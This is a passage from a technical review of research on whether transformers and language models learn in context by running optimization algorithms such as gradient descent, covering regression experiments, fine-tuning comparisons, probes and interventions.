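Even on familiar prompts, least squares had errors several orders of magnitude lower than those of Hill's transformers once there were more than 20 examples. This is compatible with the finding by Garg, Liang and colleagues that similar networks were comparable to least squares. Their network's error, as a fraction of the error from always predicting zero, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. These values look close to the error of least squares on an ordinary plot but far from it on a logarithmic one, because only rounding limits the accuracy of least squares on noise-free data.

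In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the squared error of transformers levels off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. The transformers also struggled to multiply numbers precisely. Since each step of a solver consists of multiplications, a network could follow the steps and still stop improving early. These results rule out that the transformers solve least squares exactly, but not that they run an approximate iterative algorithm.

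### Whether a learned optimizer would fail too

Defenders of the optimizer reading can reply that a learned optimizer's constants are fitted to its training data and may be wrong for other data. In the earlier example with the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 halves the error at each step. If the inputs are three times as large, the curvature rises from 2.5 to 22.5, and each step multiplies the error by −3.5. After four steps, the error is 150 times its starting size. In von Oswald's experiments, trained one-layer networks and tuned gradient descent both failed on rescaled inputs. Learned step sizes also made unrolled solvers diverge on unfamiliar codes.

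The reply works for some distribution shifts and some algorithms. The table gives the expected result when every constant comes from training and the arithmetic is exact.

| Method | Much larger inputs | Inputs from new directions | w from new directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, or conjugate gradient run to the end | works | works | works |
| Gradient descent with stored step sizes | diverges | works | works |
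| Newton's method with a stored starting constant | diverges | works | works |
| Gradient descent with a stored preconditioner matrix | can diverge | can fail | can fail |
| Bayesian average over stored tasks | works | can fail | fails |

Gradient descent with scalar step sizes treats all directions alike, so it should perform equally well on two perpendicular subspaces. Hill's networks did not perform equally well, which is evidence against both that algorithm and least squares. A stored preconditioner can fail because training may leave it near zero, or arbitrary, along directions that didn't matter during training.

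A network could also fail the test with new input directions even if its later layers contain a good solver, because its first matrix would garble the inputs. No training input uses those directions, so the training loss hardly depends on how the matrix maps them, and that part of the matrix is more or less arbitrary after training. The test with new weight vectors used ordinary inputs, so the failure there is better evidence that the network's procedure depends on the training tasks.

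If any failure can be attributed to the learned constants, though, the optimizer reading predicts nothing. Testing it requires fitting the constants on the training distribution, freezing them, and checking whether the network and the algorithm have equally large errors on new data. Hill's gradient-descent baseline has a single learning rate and starts from a random w, so it doesn't test a version with constants fitted to each layer. Von Oswald's comparison tested such a version, and for networks with separate weights in each layer, the match worsened far from the training range.

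### Covariance, prompt length and noise

Models whose computation is known can show which failures a solver shares. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) sets a model's matrices to imitate the best ridge regression for its training data. The model is robust to a change in the mean of the inputs but sensitive to a change in their covariance, which agrees with the theorems on single linear layers. Changes in the tasks or the noise mainly hurt short prompts, since a long prompt outweighs the model's prior assumptions. Adjusting one constant, the attention temperature, improves robustness. These results support the reply about learned constants, at least for covariance.

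Prompt length is a milder shift. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), longer test prompts can only lower the error of a linear attention model, and shorter ones can only raise it. But examples can also carry less information than their number suggests. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, studied prompts with inputs that resemble their neighbours. For linear attention and weak correlations, a prompt of ℓ such examples performs like one with

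ℓ_eff = ℓ (1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ)

independent examples, where ρ is the noise variance. The number k₂ is the sum of an example's squared correlations with all the examples, including itself, averaged over the prompt, so it equals 1 if they are independent. With ρ = 0.25 and k₂ = 3, 40 examples are worth about 15. Letey and colleagues trained and tested on the same correlations, so this loss is not a failure to generalize. A network that does worse on a new kind of sequence may partly be showing the same loss of information.

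The training data also affect whether a network benefits from learning an iterative method. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, found that in deep linear attention with one fixed input covariance, extra layers help only if the prompt is short. If the covariance changes from prompt to prompt, extra layers help even with unlimited examples. A preconditioner stored in the weights, like the one in Ahn's theorem, suits only a fixed covariance. Training on a single input distribution therefore gives little advantage to a method that adapts to others, which fits the improvement Hill and colleagues saw after training on several scales.

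The procedure in at least one trained network generalized after researchers replaced its learned constants. In *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a softmax transformer without feed-forward layers on 15-dimensional linear systems, applying random rotations at every layer. They could replace each layer's weights with two numbers and still reproduce its predictions closely (R² above 0.98). The layers mix the examples in a way that preserves the solution and lowers the prompt's median condition number, from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer. The error changed from layer to layer in a way that resembled neither gradient descent nor conjugate gradient.

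Lutz and colleagues then turned this update into a standalone algorithm, replacing the learned numbers with a formula and softmax with a sparse rule. The algorithm improved the condition number of all 31 real-world matrices they tried, which were far outside the network's training distribution. Because they changed the update as well as the constants, this doesn't show that the network itself would have worked on those matrices.

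## Models trained on sequences and on text

The regression networks were trained on prompts that list inputs with their answers, so their training directly rewarded learning from examples. Language models are trained on running text, which doesn't label inputs or answers, and in-context learning emerges as a by-product. Researchers have looked for optimization algorithms in small transformers trained to predict the next token of artificial sequences, and in language models with up to a few billion parameters.

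### Sequences as a source of examples

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of vectors from a linear dynamical system:

sₜ₊₁ = W\*sₜ + noise

W\* is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Each sequence has a new W\*, just as each regression prompt usually had a new w.

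Such a sequence contains a regression problem, because each vector is an input whose target is the next vector. The in-context loss at position t is

Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σⱼ |sⱼ₊₁ − Φsⱼ|²

where j runs from 1 to t − 1 and the matrix Φ is the model of the sequence. The sequence 1, 2, 4, for example, contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with the last number, 4, as the query. The correct prediction is 8. One gradient step from Φ = 0 with η = 0.1 gives Φ = 1 and predicts 4.

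As in the regression constructions with separate tokens, an earlier layer has to copy the previous vector into each token. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one linear attention layer with a causal mask can then take a gradient step at every position at once, using the pairs up to that position.

As with the hand-set regression layers, the mask stops a stack of such layers from taking exact gradient steps after the first, and the researchers expect the resulting biased method to be slower than gradient descent. Their alternative leaves the pairs unchanged and transforms the query. Let S be the sum of sⱼsⱼᵀ over the inputs so far. The layers iteratively solve

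(S + I/λ) z = sₜ

for z, where 1/λ is a ridge penalty. A single gradient step that uses z in place of the query then gives the ridge regression prediction.

In the example, without a penalty, S is 5 and z is 4/5 = 0.8. The sum of input times target is 10, so the prediction is 10 × 0.8 = 8. A simple solver with a step size of 0.1 approaches 0.8 through the values 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, which give the predictions 4, 6, 7 and 7.5. Gradient descent on Φ makes the same predictions after one to four steps, but the two procedures store different things in the tokens.

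### What the trained sequence models contained

The first test was whether transformers learn to pair successive vectors during training. In standard seven-layer transformers with softmax attention, feed-forward parts and normalization, a linear probe on the first layer's output at position 50 recovered the vector at position 49 almost perfectly, but was much worse at recovering older vectors. The first layer attended only to the current and previous tokens, whatever the data.

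The theory also predicts that a network needs more than one earlier vector when it sees only part of the system's state. It must then combine enough past observations to have at least as many numbers as the state has. Probes recovered the four preceding vectors from networks trained on this version of the task. When the system was nonlinear, early feed-forward layers came to represent the nonlinear features that generated the sequence. These results support the claim that early layers assemble a training set, but they don't show how later layers use it.

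The weights of the smallest network, a single linear attention layer trained on tokens that already held the pairs, learned to implement a nearly exact gradient step, including a learning rate and a starting model Φ₀. In a six-layer version, von Oswald and colleagues replaced the 3,200 parameters of each head with 16 numbers and lost almost no accuracy. The resulting formula was too complicated to match to their construction, so for deeper networks they relied on probes and comparisons of the loss.

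Probes for the next vector and for the transformed query z both became more accurate with depth and with longer contexts. The next-vector result is weak evidence for the proposed solver, because any network whose predictions improve from layer to layer would produce it. The result for z is more specific to that solver. Neither result shows that later layers use the information the probes recover.

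The errors of standard transformers with three and seven layers fell with context length almost exactly as the errors of three and seven steps of the construction did. The researchers had tuned the construction's constants to minimize its error, not to imitate the transformers, so the match is more convincing than if they had fitted the constants to the network. But the match is only in average error, which can be the same for different algorithms.

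They also tested a rival explanation, that the models use induction heads, a two-layer circuit found in language models. The first layer of this circuit pairs each token with the previous one, as the first layer does here. The second looks for earlier inputs similar to the current one and predicts what followed them. This lookup needs a sharply peaked softmax. But when the vectors had enough entries, replacing any one softmax layer after the first with a linear attention layer, trained to copy its outputs, barely changed the loss. The error of a lookup also grows quickly with the number of entries, whereas the error of regularized least squares hardly changes. The later layers are therefore unlikely to be performing a lookup on these tasks.

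Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks ordinary regression prompts (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on), which the networks had never seen in training. The error fell as the number of examples grew, but the networks did worse than a good regression method because the first layer pairs every two neighbouring tokens. It therefore also treats each answer as an input whose target is the next, unrelated input. For example, the prompt 1, 2, 3, 6 comes from the line y = 2x, but the pairs are (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 6), and least squares without an intercept gives a slope of 1.86 instead of 2.

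The unwanted pairs also explain why the error rose briefly before it fell. Least squares fitted to the same pairs showed the same rise, which also occurs in language models. Inserting a specially trained separator token between examples improved the predictions considerably. The mechanism has more support because it explains the network's errors on a new task as well as its successes.

Von Oswald and colleagues call these networks mesa-optimizers, learned models that run an optimization process of their own. They studied continuous vectors from simple systems, and they say more work is needed to characterize the phenomenon in other settings.

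### In-context learning as fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the stronger claim that reading examples in a prompt has much the same effect on a language model as fine-tuning it on them. In this account, gradient descent changes the language model's own weights rather than a small linear model of the examples.

Their derivation begins with a linear layer with weights W. Fine-tuning on example i adds eᵢxᵢᵀ to W, where xᵢ is the layer's input and eᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by minus the learning rate. For a new input x, the layer then computes

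(W + Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ) x = Wx + Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The last sum is linear attention with xᵢ as keys and eᵢ as values. Dai and colleagues apply the identity in reverse. Without the softmax, an attention head's output for the query vector q is

W₀q + (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

where W₀ collects the tokens of the test question and the sum runs over the tokens of the examples. They call the values vᵢ "meta-gradients" and the sum an update to W₀.

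The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that vᵢ is the gradient of a loss that fine-tuning would lower. In fine-tuning, eᵢ measures an error, whereas vᵢ is the output of the value matrix, even in a network with random weights. Linear attention always equals one gradient step on the problem of predicting values from keys, but that problem may be unrelated to the task in the prompt. Also, W₀ is the same with and without the examples only in the first layer, because in later layers the tokens of the question already contain information from the examples.

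The evidence for the claim therefore has to come from experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They compared prompting with up to 32 examples to fine-tuning on the same examples. To make the two procedures similar, they fine-tuned with one step per example, in the order of the prompt, and changed only the key and value matrices.

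| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, share that the prompt also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Cosine between the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between attention weights within the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

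The first row looks impressive mainly because the prompts worked so well. On one sentiment task, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the prompt. The prompt must therefore have corrected at least 75% of the original mistakes, whether or not it works like fine-tuning. Its overlap with fine-tuning on this task was 91.8%. The cosines in the second row correspond to angles of 77 to 79 degrees, so the changes produced by prompting and fine-tuning point in mostly different directions.

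Dai and colleagues also added a momentum term to attention, a running average of past values, and trained models with 350 million parameters. Perplexity fell from 15.14 to 15.02 on texts of 1,024 tokens, and average accuracy on six in-context tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. They take this as support for interpreting attention as gradient descent. But the term also gives recent tokens more influence, and they note that this is already known to help language models.

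### Scores from untrained models

Random changes are a weak baseline, because even an untrained transformer processes the examples in a structured way. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and included untrained models, which cannot learn in context.

They first corrected two of the measures. The original study normalized the attention outputs before subtracting them, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the output without examples is (1, 0, 0), the prompt adds (0, √3, 0) and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, √3). These changes are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Normalizing the two resulting outputs gives (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87). Subtracting (1, 0, 0) from each leaves −0.5 in both first entries, which raises the cosine to 0.25. On the six tasks, removing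 the normalization lowered the average score from 0.187 to 0.102.

The original measure of attention weights had a different fault. It compared the weights themselves, which are similar under both procedures because both start from the same model. Deutch and colleagues instead compared the changes in the weights. The next table averages their corrected scores over five of the tasks.

| 1.3B model | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
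|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.086 | 0.220 |
| Only embeddings and normalization trained | 0.124 | 0.102 |
| Untrained | 0.088 | 0.150 |

Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones. This is true of attention outputs, but for attention weights the trained model has the higher average, largely because it scored 0.31 on one task where the untrained model scored 0.05. The scores on outputs therefore provide no evidence that training produces something like fine-tuning, and the scores on attention weights provide a little.

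### Information from later layers

The same study gives a reason why a forward pass cannot carry out ordinary fine-tuning. When fine-tuning updates layer 5 of a 24-layer model, the gradient depends on how layers 6 to 24 turn layer 5's output into a prediction, but when the model reads a prompt, layer 5 receives information only from the layers below it. Deutch and colleagues call this constraint layer causality.

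One version of gradient descent updates each layer using only information available up to that layer, as in-context learning does. It applies the model's final normalization and output matrix after each layer to get an early prediction of the next token, then uses the loss of that prediction to update only that layer's attention weights. Its average similarity to in-context learning was 0.167 for attention outputs, compared with 0.102 for ordinary fine-tuning. For changes in attention weights, the averages were 0.336 and 0.267.

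These scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out irrelevant causes, such as the larger gradients that their method produces. They also point out that the argument does not apply to the regression studies. The formula for a gradient step on a linear model of the examples uses only the inputs, the targets and the current predictions, all of which a layer can read from the tokens below it. Evidence against fine-tuning as a model of in-context learning therefore does not rule out that layers compute such steps.

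### The order of the examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested whether in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent, mainly on the open language model LLaMa-7B. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradients of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. If in-context learning were the same algorithm, shuffling the examples in the prompt would not change the model's output.

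They shuffled eight examples from a news classification task into ten different orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. In-context learning was much more sensitive to the order than fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning used stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two optimizers that process the examples in small batches. Qwen-7B and GPT-J, two other open models, behaved similarly.

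The result rules out full-batch gradient descent on the whole model. Deutch and colleagues reply that it is weaker evidence against fine-tuning that goes through the examples once, as in the original comparison, because order matters in that case. Shen and colleagues measured their fine-tuned models after every 20 passes through the examples, up to 200, and found that sensitivity to order decreased as training went on.

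Shen and colleagues also argue that order sensitivity counts against gradient descent on a small model inside the transformer. That doesn't follow for a network with a causal mask, because the mask alone makes the output depend on order. For example, with η/N = 0.1, the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the query 3, two hand-set gradient descent layers with the mask predict 3.78 if (1, 2) comes first and 3.84 if (2, 3) comes first.

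### Differences in the output distribution

Accuracy can hide differences between two methods, so Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens after in-context learning and after fine-tuning. They used four classification tasks with one to eight examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, their guess at where a smaller internal model might be.

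The top tokens overlapped less between in-context learning and any kind of fine-tuning than between two shuffled versions of the same prompt. But when Shen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes, most pairs also had little overlap except early in training. Low overlap is therefore normal even between two runs of gradient descent, so it is weak evidence that in-context learning is a different kind of process.

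The difference in accuracy is harder to dismiss. In most settings in-context learning was more accurate than fine-tuning and improved faster as the number of examples grew. Fine-tuning reached 42% on news classification with eight examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompt mostly helps the model recognize a task it already knows, whereas fine-tuning on so few examples overfits. Changing one value matrix is also only a guess at the internal model, and they acknowledge that they could not search every subset of weights.

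They also argue that the hand-set constructions are too sparse. If LLaMa-7B used the gradient descent weights of the regression study, more than 99.99% of the entries in its query and key matrices would be zero, but the measured share is much lower. This comparison depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its vectors, because rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix to compensate would fill in the zeros without changing what the attention layers compute. A fair test would have to check whether the pattern appears in any coordinate system.

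### Context as a change to the weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) derived an exact relation between a prompt and a change of weights that also holds for softmax attention. The weights that change are those of W, the first matrix of the feed-forward part, which multiplies the attention layer's output.

Let a be the attention output for a token without the context, and a + δ the output with it. The question is which matrix ΔW makes the feed-forward part behave without the context as it normally does with it:

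(W + ΔW) a = W(a + δ)

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The one with the smallest entries, measured by their sum of squares, is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

This matrix has rank one, so its output depends on only one direction of the input. If W is the identity, a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1), then ΔW has a 1 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. Adding it to W turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), as the context would. With residual connections, the formula also requires a change to a vector.

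Each token needs its own ΔW. In the example, the patch has no effect on a second token whose output without context is (0, 1), although the context may change that token's output too. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all inputs, so Dherin and colleagues also look for a single patch that approximates the separate ones, as a way of compressing prompts.

Adding the context one token at a time gives a sequence of matrices, and Dherin and colleagues write each change as a gradient step on a loss that is linear in W. They acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way, just as any single layer can be written as a descent step on a suitable linear energy. The direction of each step is particular to their sequence and depends on how much the newest token changed the attention output. Because the relation holds for every prompt and for untrained weights, it is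 not evidence that a model has learned to optimize anything.

With linear attention and specially chosen weights, the step becomes full-batch gradient descent on least squares, as in the hand-set construction. This again shows only what a transformer could do. Dherin and colleagues state that the network never computes the weight changes. In their experiments on prompts with linear functions, they report that the implicit changes closely follow those of fine-tuning.

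### Hidden Markov sequences

A hidden Markov model has a state that an observer cannot see. At each step, it emits a symbol at random, with probabilities that depend on the state, and then moves at random to a new state. The best possible predictor keeps a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given all the symbols so far, and updates it after every symbol. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used sequences from hidden Markov models to study language models trained on ordinary text.

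Researchers gave sequences of up to 4,096 symbols to 12 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. In 75 settings with four hidden states, the models' predictions generally approached those of a predictor given the true probabilities. No classical algorithm matched the models in every setting, but three classes of algorithm came close enough to remain candidates. Linear n-gram methods fit a linear map from the last n symbols to the next one. Nonlinear n-gram methods do the same with combinations of those symbols. Spectral methods estimate how often pairs and triples of symbols occur and use these estimates to update a belief.

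Dai and colleagues then proved that a transformer could run each of the three. For the n-gram methods, a transformer can imitate gradient descent on the loss of a classifier that predicts the next symbol, with both the transformer's depth and the number of steps growing with log n. The proofs construct such transformers but don't show whether any language model works this way.

They also trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head on one fixed hidden Markov model. It learned almost exactly the best linear predictor from the last few symbols. But because the hidden Markov model was fixed, the network could store this predictor in its weights during training and didn't have to learn anything from the prompt. Its agreement with the n-gram method therefore isn't evidence of an optimizer in the forward pass.

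The evidence about pretrained models comes mainly from the 28-layer model Qwen-3-1.7B. Dai and colleagues projected each layer's activations onto the few directions in which they varied most, then trained a linear probe to recover quantities that a candidate algorithm would compute. To test whether the model uses these quantities, they ran the model on one sequence and replaced part of its activation with the corresponding part from another sequence. If the model's prediction shifted to what the second sequence implied, they concluded that the replaced part affects the computation.

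Probes and interventions did not always agree. When the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, probes could recover the belief from the first three layers, but replacing the whole activation there did not steer the prediction. In every setting compared, probes could also recover the prediction of a bigram rule, which uses only the latest symbol. Changing that prediction affected the output only when the latest symbol nearly revealed the hidden state. In OLMo-2-1B, which performed poorly on the task, probes recovered the belief well, but interventions had no effect at any layer.

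The linear n-gram prediction had the strongest effect overall among the candidate algorithms. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models learn "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations". Both the outputs and the interventions support the finite window. The evidence for gradient descent is much weaker, because the intervention changed the predicted scores for the next symbol, which should influence the output whatever algorithm produced them. The fitted map from symbols to scores is closer to what an optimizer would update, but they report only probes for it. Their comparison also included n-gram maps fitted by ridge regression, which needs no gradient steps. The experiment doesn't show successive layers reducing the error of such a map.

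### The sizes of the models tested

| Study | Models | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues | up to 7 layers, artificial sequences | weights, probes, losses |
| Dai and colleagues, 2022 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters | similarity to fine-tuning |
| Deutch and colleagues | 1.3 billion | similarity to fine-tuning, with untrained models |
| Shen and colleagues | 1.5 to 7 billion | outputs, order of examples |
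| Dherin and colleagues | 10 layers, linear functions | exact algebra, comparison with fine-tuning |
| Dai and colleagues, 2026 | 0.6 to 8 billion, internals mainly at 1.7 billion | outputs, probes, interventions |

None of these studies tested a current frontier model. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the detailed work on activations used much smaller ones. Shen and colleagues found that the gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning changed little between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but they compared only four models on one task. Researchers can use prompts to test the behaviour of any model that returns probabilities, but probes and interventions require access to its activations, which outside researchers don't have when a developer keeps the weights private.

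## What evidence shows that a network runs an optimization algorithm

The studies described so far use several kinds of evidence, from hand-set weights to changes made inside a trained network. One can rank them by how many rival explanations each leaves open.

### Six tests, from weakest to strongest

The weakest evidence is a construction, meaning a choice of weights that makes the network run the algorithm, because it shows only that the architecture can run it. Agreement between the network's final predictions and the algorithm's is a little stronger, because it excludes methods that make different errors on ordinary prompts. Agreement layer by layer also excludes methods that reach the same answer through different intermediate steps or at a different rate.

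The fourth test compares the trained weights with weights constructed to implement the algorithm. An exact match proves that the network computes the algorithm on every input, but researchers have found near-exact matches only in networks with very few weights. The fifth test checks whether the network and the algorithm fail in the same way on data unlike the training data. A solver with stored constants fails in particular ways, such as diverging on large inputs, and an unrelated method is unlikely to fail by the same amount.

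The sixth test is to intervene on a quantity that an iterative solver improves or uses at every step, such as the current estimate of w, the residuals (the errors left on the examples) or a preconditioner. If a researcher changes this quantity in a middle layer, the later layers should respond as the algorithm implies. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, tried a simple version on 25 small regression networks, and it worked fully in four.

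The table sets the main studies against these tests. A dash means that a study's main results don't include the test.

| Study | Weights exist | Outputs agree | Layers agree | Weights match | Unfamiliar data | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues, one linear layer | yes | yes | — | yes | yes | — |
| von Oswald and colleagues, five linear layers | yes | yes | — | some seeds | partly | — |
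| Ahn and colleagues, one linear layer | yes | — | — | proved for the best weights | — | — |
| Akyürek and colleagues | yes | method varies with depth | probes only | — | — | — |
| Fu and colleagues, 12 layers | yes | yes | yes, with several solvers | no | — | — |
| Raventós and colleagues | — | yes, with enough training tasks | — | — | new tasks only | — |
| Hill and colleagues | — | roughly | — | — | no | — |
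| von Oswald and colleagues, sequences | yes | average error | probes only | one layer | yes, on regression prompts | — |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | — | — | probes only | — | — | 4 of 25 |
| Dai and colleagues, 2026 | yes | three candidates | probes only | — | — | partly |

The evidence in the first row is stronger than the dashes make it look, because the network's weights match the construction and a single layer has no later layers that could respond to an intervention. Intervention evidence is missing for deeper networks, where it would be informative.

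### Several methods, one answer

Matching predictions are weak evidence that a network runs a particular algorithm, because very different methods can give the same answer. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query is x = 3. The loss has curvature 2.5, so one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 0.4 reaches the slope 2 and predicts 6. Newton's method also predicts 6 once it has converged, and so does the closed formula, which divides Σxy = 10 by Σx² = 5 to get the slope.

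A fourth method multiplies the first target by the ratio of the query to the first input, which gives 2 × 3/1 = 6 without estimating the slope w. Kantamneni and colleagues use this example to show that a network can solve such a task without representing w.

Other prompts separate the four methods. In the table, Newton's method starts from the stored value 0.1.

| Examples | One gradient step | Newton's method | Closed formula | Ratio rule |
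|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 2), (2, 3) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6 |
| (1, 2), (3, 6) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 2), (5, 10) | 31.2 | diverges | 6 | 6 |

Changing a target distinguishes only the ratio rule from the least-squares formula. With the inputs 1 and 2, the gradient step equals the least-squares answer whatever the targets are, so no number of noisy prompts with these inputs can distinguish the two. Changing the inputs changes the curvature, and the gradient step then gives a different answer. Newton's method fails once Σx² exceeds 20, because its starting value is then too large. But if the network computes a safe starting value from the prompt, as in the hand-set Newton construction, the converged method matches the formula on every prompt, and only the values in the middle layers can distinguish them.

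Test error alone may not show which algorithm a trained network runs. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) reports five training runs of a transformer that could use layer normalization to divide by the variance of the inputs. Two runs had almost equal test errors, 0.000101 and 0.000109, but the correlations between the normalization and that variance were 0.66 and 0.99, respectively. The second network probably divides by the variance this way, while the first seems to rely partly on something else.

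The essay *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* criticizes the regression results of von Oswald and colleagues. It accepts the result for one linear layer, but objects that with GD++ the researchers had free constants to adjust until the algorithm matched the deeper networks. It also treats it as suspicious that GD++ appears in two-layer networks but not in one-layer networks.

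GD++ transforms the inputs for the next layer. In a one-layer network, the transformation cannot affect the prediction, so training does not favor it. The objection about free constants is fair, so tests on unfamiliar data should keep those constants fixed.

### Changing the estimate inside a network

The hand-set gradient descent network shows how specific predictions about an intervention can be. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a learning rate of 0.2, the estimated slope after two layers is 1.5. The network stores this estimate in both the example tokens, which hold the residuals 0.5 and 1, and the query token, which holds −4.5, the negative of the current prediction.

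To lower the estimate to 1, a researcher has to change the residuals to 1 and 2 and the query entry to −3. The table shows what happens two layers later if the researcher makes all or some of these changes.

| Change after layer 2 | Prediction after layer 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.625 |
| Residuals and query entry | 5.25 |
| Query entry only | 4.125 |
| Residuals only | 6.75 |

The complete change first lowers the prediction by 1.5. The next two layers then remove three quarters of that difference because they continue descending from the new estimate. Changing only the query entry leaves the difference at 1.5, since no layer reads that entry to compute an error. An experimenter who thought the estimate was stored only in the query token could wrongly conclude that the network does not optimize. If the network carried a readable copy of the estimate that no later layer used, changing that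 copy would leave the prediction at 5.625.

The size of the response also distinguishes between solvers. If a change leaves a solver's estimate 10% too low, the next gradient step on this prompt halves the error to 5%, while a Newton iteration squares it to 1%.

Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to this experiment. Their networks had one to five layers, one attention head each and no normalization, and learned y = wx with a new w for every sequence. The researchers fitted a map from w and w² to the activations, used it to set w to 0.5 there for every sequence, and calculated the slope implied by the outputs. The intervention worked in four networks, partly worked in five and failed in 16. In networks that had encoded w as w², the implied slopes split between 0.5 and −0.5.

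Success in this test shows that a network uses w, but not how it computes w. A network using the closed formula, gradient descent or Newton's method would pass, because all three end with a slope that the network multiplies by the query. Failure could mean that the network uses the ratio rule, which has no w to change, or that the map missed part of the encoding. Only changing an intermediate value and measuring how several later layers respond can provide evidence on whether the network iterates.

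### Quantities that probes find but networks do not use

Many studies in the first table rely on probes, which show that the activations contain a quantity. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, sorts such claims into three grades. A quantity is weakly decodable if a probe can read it from activations similar to the probe's training data, and strongly decodable if the probe still works after the inputs that the quantity depends on are changed. It is steerable if changing it inside the network changes what the network does.

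In linear regression, decoding the weight vector w from a network's activations is weak evidence that the network solved for w. If the inputs have equal variance in every direction and the prompt is long, Xᵀy is nearly proportional to w. A probe trained to find w may therefore be reading Xᵀy, which one attention layer can compute without solving the regression. Prompts whose inputs vary more in some directions than others would distinguish the two cases, because Xᵀy would then generally point in a different direction from w.

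Even a probe that passes that check may read from directions that the network ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how ordinary least squares leads to this. Consider one of the directions in which the activations vary independently, and let v be the variance along it and c its covariance with the quantity of interest. A linear probe gives this direction the weight

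c / (v + λ/n)

where λ is a ridge penalty and n the number of samples. Suppose a direction that the network uses has c = 0.5 and v = 1, and a nearly constant direction has an accidental c of 0.001 and v = 0.0001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the useless direction. With λ/n = 0.01, they are 0.5 and 0.1.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B, in which earlier work had found a direction that influences its answers about when a person was born. They took the activation for one person's name and replaced its component along a probe's direction with the component for another person. They measured how far the model's predicted birth decade was from the second person's. The probe without a penalty decoded birth years best, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.25 for a ridge probe. But it was the least informative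 about the model's computation, because swapping along its direction left the prediction error at 13.7, the same as making no change. Swapping along the ridge probe's direction lowered the error to 7.1, and a direction trained directly on the outcome of the swaps lowered it to 6.4.

There is a similar gap between what probes can read and what the network uses in Hierarchical Reasoning Models, which are designed to update their internal states repeatedly while solving puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that probes could read many task variables from these states, but deleting the probes' directions showed that the computation did not specially depend on them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this distinction to a 2021 method that removes what a probe found and measures the effect on behaviour, which showed that probe accuracy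 was a poor guide to importance.

To guard against this problem in their language models, Dai and colleagues replaced the whole activation, replaced only the directions with the most variance, or made the smallest change that would alter the probe's reading. In later layers, all three interventions steered the predictions, which is much better evidence than the probes alone.

Their probes for the fitted n-gram map, the part an optimizer would update, gave a less favourable result. The error was low in the first layers, rose through layer 17 and then fell towards the end. If a solver refined the map at every layer, the map in the activations should become steadily more accurate. The pattern doesn't support the idea of such a solver, but it doesn't rule one out, because a probe's error also depends on how the network encodes the map.

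### When any algorithm fits any network

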